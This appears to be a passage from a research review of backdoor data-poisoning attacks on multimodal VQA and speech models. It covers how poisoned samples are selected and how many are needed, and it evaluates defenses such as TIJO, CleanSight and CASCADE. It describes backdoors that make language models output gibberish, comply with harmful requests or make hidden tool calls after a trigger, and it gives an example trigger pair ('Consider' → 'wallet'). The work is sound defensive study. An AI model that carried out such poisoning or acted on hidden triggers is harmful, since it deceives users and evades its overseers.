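Han and colleagues give no poisoning rate or random baseline for this test, so we can't tell whether selection helped. On MCAN, random question-only poisoning had reached 72.68% with 31 samples and 80.24% with 44, so the 75.60% in this test could be better or worse than random selection. They conclude that sample rankings are consistent across networks, but they did not compare the rankings.

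Earlier work on images suggests that sample selection can keep some of its benefit when the network changes. Xia and colleagues still needed 9% to 59% fewer poisoned samples when they did not know the victim's setup. But *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) reports that performance drops when the attacker's trial run differs from the victim's training.

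### Other ways of choosing samples

Selection can make a much larger difference in clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger but leaves the correct label in place. *Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen et al., 2025) used a pre-trained network to find images unlike others in the target class. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (0.05%) and an optimised trigger, ASR was 56.16% for random images, 89.65% for the unusual ones and 13.06% for the most typical ones. An unusual image gives the network few other clues to its label, so the network relies more on the trigger.

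Han and colleagues' attacks change the labels, which makes the backdoor easier to learn and leaves less for selection to improve. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) likewise states that random selection has been good enough for attacks that change labels and that clean-label attacks have more room for improvement.

Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, also changed labels, but preferred typical images to unusual ones. They considered only images close to the average of their original class, then estimated how much poisoning each would help the attack. The two approaches may be compatible, because a typical cat relabelled as an aeroplane and an aeroplane that looks unlike other aeroplanes both contain little, apart from the trigger, that would lead the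 network to predict "aeroplane".

Wei and colleagues also found that earlier scores depended on a clearly visible trigger. On ImageNet-10, with 1% of the images poisoned (roughly 130), halving the trigger's strength cut ASR by more than 40% for both the forgetting score and Wu and colleagues' distance score. Selection by forgetting score had taken very uneven numbers of images from different classes, and the backdoor worked poorly on some classes. Wei and colleagues' method takes the same number from each class. BAGS doesn't balance its selection this way, and nobody has reported a similar test of it.

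Scoring samples one at a time may also select samples that are nearly redundant. BAGS might be especially prone to this, because it gives higher scores to samples whose gradients agree with those of the rest of the set. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no surrogate model. The method divides the images into as many clusters as there are samples to poison and takes the most central image from each. Across six image tests, its ASR averaged 96.30%, and it beat the best competing method in each test by an average of 4.6 points.

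*Pick Your Poison* (2026) searches for sets of samples that work well together. In three backdoor settings on an 8-billion-parameter language model, this raised ASR by an average of 30 points over the strongest methods based on individual influence. Selection can evidently make a large difference in some settings, although it saved only two or three samples on BUTD.

Results from very small poisoned sets are hard to interpret. In tests on code models, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) found that ASR varied widely at the smallest budgets for every method, including random selection. For one type of trigger, the forgetting score again could not distinguish between most candidates, because the model never forgot 96.4% of them.

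### Number of samples or share of the data

The smallest successful attacks on VQA and speech used similar numbers of samples, although the VQA dataset is almost ten times larger. With random selection, 27 VQA samples and 23 speech samples each gave an attack success rate of about 88%. The corresponding poisoning rates are 0.006% and 0.05%, which makes VQA look far easier to attack.

Research on language models supports measuring poison by the number of samples rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more data. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, while planting 100 did not.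 The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They caution that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors.

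Other behaviours can require many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied hidden tool calls by AI agents, using 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The ASR again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when they made up almost half the data.

The similar numbers on VQA and speech are only suggestive for multimodal models. The two tasks use different networks, triggers and targets, and Han and colleagues never varied the amount of clean data alone. The network can matter a great deal even on the same dataset. Poisoning 44 random VQA samples was plenty for BUTD but had no effect on MFB.

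## Defenses: what has been tested and what has not

Han and colleagues discuss countermeasures but report no defense experiments in the main text or appendices. They suggest that data buyers take part in collecting and labelling the data, that people inspect the highest-scoring samples, and that defenders apply existing single-modality defenses to each modality.

They expect defense to be hard, partly because so few samples are poisoned. They also point out that Mix-attack can plant up to 2^K − 1 backdoors in a model with K modalities, one for each combination of triggers, so a model with two modalities can have three. On VQA, however, the image trigger never worked alone after Mix-attack, and the other two combinations both include the trigger word. A defense that reliably neutralized the trigger word would therefore stop the whole attack.

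### Checking the training data

A company could avoid malicious suppliers by collecting and labelling its own data, but doing this for 443,000 questions is expensive. If it instead relabelled a random 1% of the data as a spot check, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of 22 poisoned samples.

Inspectors would easily recognise a poisoned VQA sample. One that Mix-attack selected pairs the question "Consider Is this a horse?" with the answer "wallet". Finding such a sample is harder, and BAGS is little help to a defender because computing it requires a set of poisoned samples, and a defender knows neither the trigger nor the target.

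A defender could still compute the simplest version of the score, the length of the gradient, using the labels already in the data. But Han and colleagues used their scores only to rank poisoned samples against each other, not to separate them from clean ones. Many clean samples probably have long gradients too, because even a clean network gets many VQA answers wrong.

The rarity of poisoned samples also makes filtering difficult. A filter that catches all 22 poisoned samples but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag about 4,430 clean samples, so only about one flagged sample in 200 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.005% of the clean data. In the smaller speech dataset, a filter with the same 1% error rate would flag about 458 clean clips alongside 23 poisoned ones, so about one flagged clip in 21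 would be poisoned.

Checking 4,452 samples by hand would take about 37 hours at half a minute each. Discarding them all would be easier, and losing 1% of the training data probably wouldn't hurt accuracy much.

The filter might work without catching every poisoned sample. With random question-only poisoning, ASR on BUTD was 14 points lower with 27 samples than with 31. An attack this close to the minimum number of samples might fail if it lost a few more, but Han and colleagues did not test smaller sets or remove samples from a finished set.

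A defender might catch this particular attack much more simply, by searching the training questions for opening words that nearly always go with one answer. This would not require knowing the trigger word or the target answer in advance. All 22 poisoned questions would start with "Consider", which hardly ever begins a question in this dataset, and have the answer "wallet". Based on how rarely "wallet" is a correct answer, only about eight clean training questions should have it, so the poisoned samples would nearly quadruple the total. The search would work only for triggers that are fixed words, and Han and colleagues did not try it.

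### Reconstructing the trigger from the finished model

Defenders can also examine the trained model. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for detecting the dual-key backdoors described earlier, which need a trigger in both the image and the question. The defender needs the model and a few clean samples, but not the training data.

The method tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer ỹ, it searches for one word and one change to the image that together make the model give that answer to every question:

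$$\min_{t_{adv},\,f_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\tilde y,\;f(A(t_{adv},t),\,B(D(x),f_{adv}))\big)\Big].$$

Here t is the question, x is the image and D is the object detector. A adds the candidate word t_adv to the question, and B adds the candidate image change f_adv to the detector's output. If the model has a backdoor and ỹ is its target, the search should reach a very low loss. Sur and colleagues give the lowest loss across all answers to a small classifier, which they train on models known to be clean or backdoored.

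Searching for the image trigger among pixels failed. The detector might not pick out the region containing a candidate patch, and even when forced to, it did not reliably preserve useful information about the patch. The search therefore used the detector's output instead, where adding the same change to all 36 image regions worked much better than adding it to one.

Sur and colleagues evaluated the method on more than 800 VQA models. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5.

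| Backdoor trigger | Best earlier method | TIJO, searching questions | TIJO, searching images | TIJO, searching both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Image only, plain patch | 0.98 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Image only, optimised patch | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Dual-key | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The dual-key results support Han and colleagues' warning that single-modality defenses can miss a backdoor that depends on two triggers. However, Han and colleagues' own VQA attack works with the trigger word alone. Sur and colleagues detected question-only backdoors with an AUC of 0.98, and searching only the questions worked just as well as searching questions and images together.

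That makes TIJO a promising defense against Han and colleagues' VQA attack, though nobody has reported trying it. Sur and colleagues do not break down their results by the number of poisoned samples. TIJO never sees the training data, so this number should matter only through its effect on the backdoor's strength. A backdoor that works 85% of the time would probably leave a higher loss than one that always works, making the backdoored model harder to tell from a clean one.

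False alarms could be a bigger problem, because some clean models also reached a loss near zero, as if they had a backdoor. This happened most with two versions of BAN and an efficient version of BUTD. Han and colleagues attacked one of those BAN versions and what appears to be the same version of BUTD. A company checking a single model would also need a collection of similar clean and backdoored models to train the classifier.

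The method would need changes to work on the speech model. Sound and video both allow a gradient-based search, but the model outputs sentences, so a defender has no short list of answers to try. The defender might instead search for triggers that insert a particular word into every transcript, and repeat the search for each word in a vocabulary.

### Detecting triggered images by attention

In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CleanSight, which checks each input as the model processes it. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each piece of the input contributes to the next word of the answer. The researchers found that in backdoored models, the part of the image containing the trigger drew attention away from the text. When they spread attention evenly over the image, the backdoor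 stopped working even though the trigger was still there.

CleanSight measures this shift in several middle layers of the model. Each layer has a number of attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights α. For head h in layer l, the method calculates the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the prompt, then measures how far the full list of ratios s lies from its usual values:

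$$S^{l,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_j^{l,h}}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha_j^{l,h}},\qquad d(s)=\left\lVert\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2.$$

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from 200 clean samples. If an input's d is higher than that of 99% of those samples, CleanSight hides the image pieces that receive unusually high attention from the later layers.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 samples, half of them poisoned. On two VQA datasets, CleanSight reduced ASR from nearly 100% to at most 4.74% across six attacks. They also tested lower poisoning rates. The table shows these rates as numbers of poisoned samples, with ASR in per cent before and after the defense.

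| Poisoned samples | Small patch | Blended picture | Invisible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (50%) | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 0 |
| 300 (10%) | 98.8 → 0 | 92.6 → 0 | 37.1 → 0.03 |
| 30 (1%) | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 2.7 | 57.0 → 2.3 |
| 3 (0.1%) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The row for 30 samples is the most relevant here, because Han and colleagues' smallest VQA attacks used about that many. In that row, CleanSight still detected at least 97% of triggered inputs. The zeros in the last row are not evidence about the defense, because three samples were too few to plant a backdoor. The invisible trigger had a higher ASR before defense with 30 samples than with 300, so the ASRs before defense are probably quite noisy.

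All of these triggers were in the image. CleanSight would probably not stop a question-only trigger, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. A trigger word might change the attention ratios enough for CleanSight to detect it, because d measures deviations in both directions. But CleanSight would then hide parts of the image and leave the word in the question.

The method does not transfer easily to the speech model either. That model joins its sound and video features before the shared attention layers, so a defender has no separate sound and video pieces whose attention can be compared.

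### Filtering image-text pairs before training

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, which filters training data to protect models such as CLIP that learn to match images with captions. This would suit a company that buys data from an untrusted supplier. In the attacks it defends against, the attacker puts a trigger in an image and replaces its caption with one about the target, such as a banana.

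CASCADE first looks for captions that don't fit their images. It uses an image-captioning model to predict what each caption's numerical representation should be, then compares how well the predicted and actual captions match the image. The 100 pairs with the largest discrepancies become a reference set of suspected poison. Many other pairs remain uncertain after this step.

The second step relies on poisoned captions resembling each other, since they all describe the same target. For each uncertain caption, the method calculates n, its average dissimilarity to the reference captions, and compares it with the same measure n_i for each of the q reference captions:

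$$p=\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathbb{1}[n_i\geq n]}{q+1}.$$

A small p means the caption is unlike the suspected poison, so CASCADE keeps the pair if p is at or below a chosen threshold ε. If poisoned captions and reference captions come from the same distribution, the chance of keeping a poisoned pair is at most ε.

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE against nine attacks on CC3M, a dataset of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs. At the threshold needed to catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE wrongly flagged an average of 5.79% of the clean ones. Filtering reduced the average attack success rate from 80.37% to 0.12%. Models trained on the filtered data scored 58.17% on ordinary image classification, compared with 59.69% for models trained on clean data. This supports the idea that a defender can discard some clean data without losing much accuracy.

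These attacks were far larger than Han and colleagues'. The main poisoning rate was 0.5%, or about 16,500 pairs if the experiments used all of CC3M, and the lowest was 0.3%, or about 9,900. With only 22 poisoned samples, at least 78 of the 100 samples in the reference set would be clean. Chen and colleagues tested reference sets that they had built by hand to be 80% clean, and the AUC for separating poisoned from clean pairs stayed between 0.87 and 0.99. In a real search, though, the first step would have to rank the 22 poisoned samples among the 100 most suspicious of 443,000.

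CASCADE might work on question-only triggers, because it does not look for the trigger. It would need a different first step for VQA, where correct answers such as "yes" or "2" do not describe the image. The second step suits Han and colleagues' attack better, because every poisoned sample has the same answer and nearly all the effective ones start with the same word.

For speech, the equivalent defense would compare each transcript with a separate recogniser's output. The attack adds only one word to an otherwise correct transcript, so ordinary recognition errors could easily hide the difference. Neither adaptation has been tested.

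### BackdoorMBTI and audio-video models

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide a toolkit, *BackdoorMBTI*, for comparing backdoor defenses on images, text and audio. They tested each type of data separately, with 10% of the training data poisoned, and several defenses failed on text or audio. The 17 attacks in the paper do not include BAGS.

BackdoorMBTI later added BAGS. The toolkit's *Supported Tasks* page has instructions for generating poisoned VQA data with BAGS, but includes no defense to run on that data and no results. For contrastive models, the page covers both an attack and a defense. The section on audio-visual backdoors contains only a notice that the documentation is under development.

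No published work appears to test a defense on an audio-video speech recogniser. Han and colleagues' results suggest that single-modality defenses might work against the smallest attacks on such a model but not the larger ones. With 23 poisoned samples (0.05%), the video trigger still worked alone, so a defense that examined only the video might find it. After Co-attack with 229 poisoned samples (0.5%), neither trigger alone worked more than 12.61% of the time, but the two together worked 96.95% of the time. A defender would then probably have to search both modalities at once, as Sur and colleagues did for dual-key backdoors.
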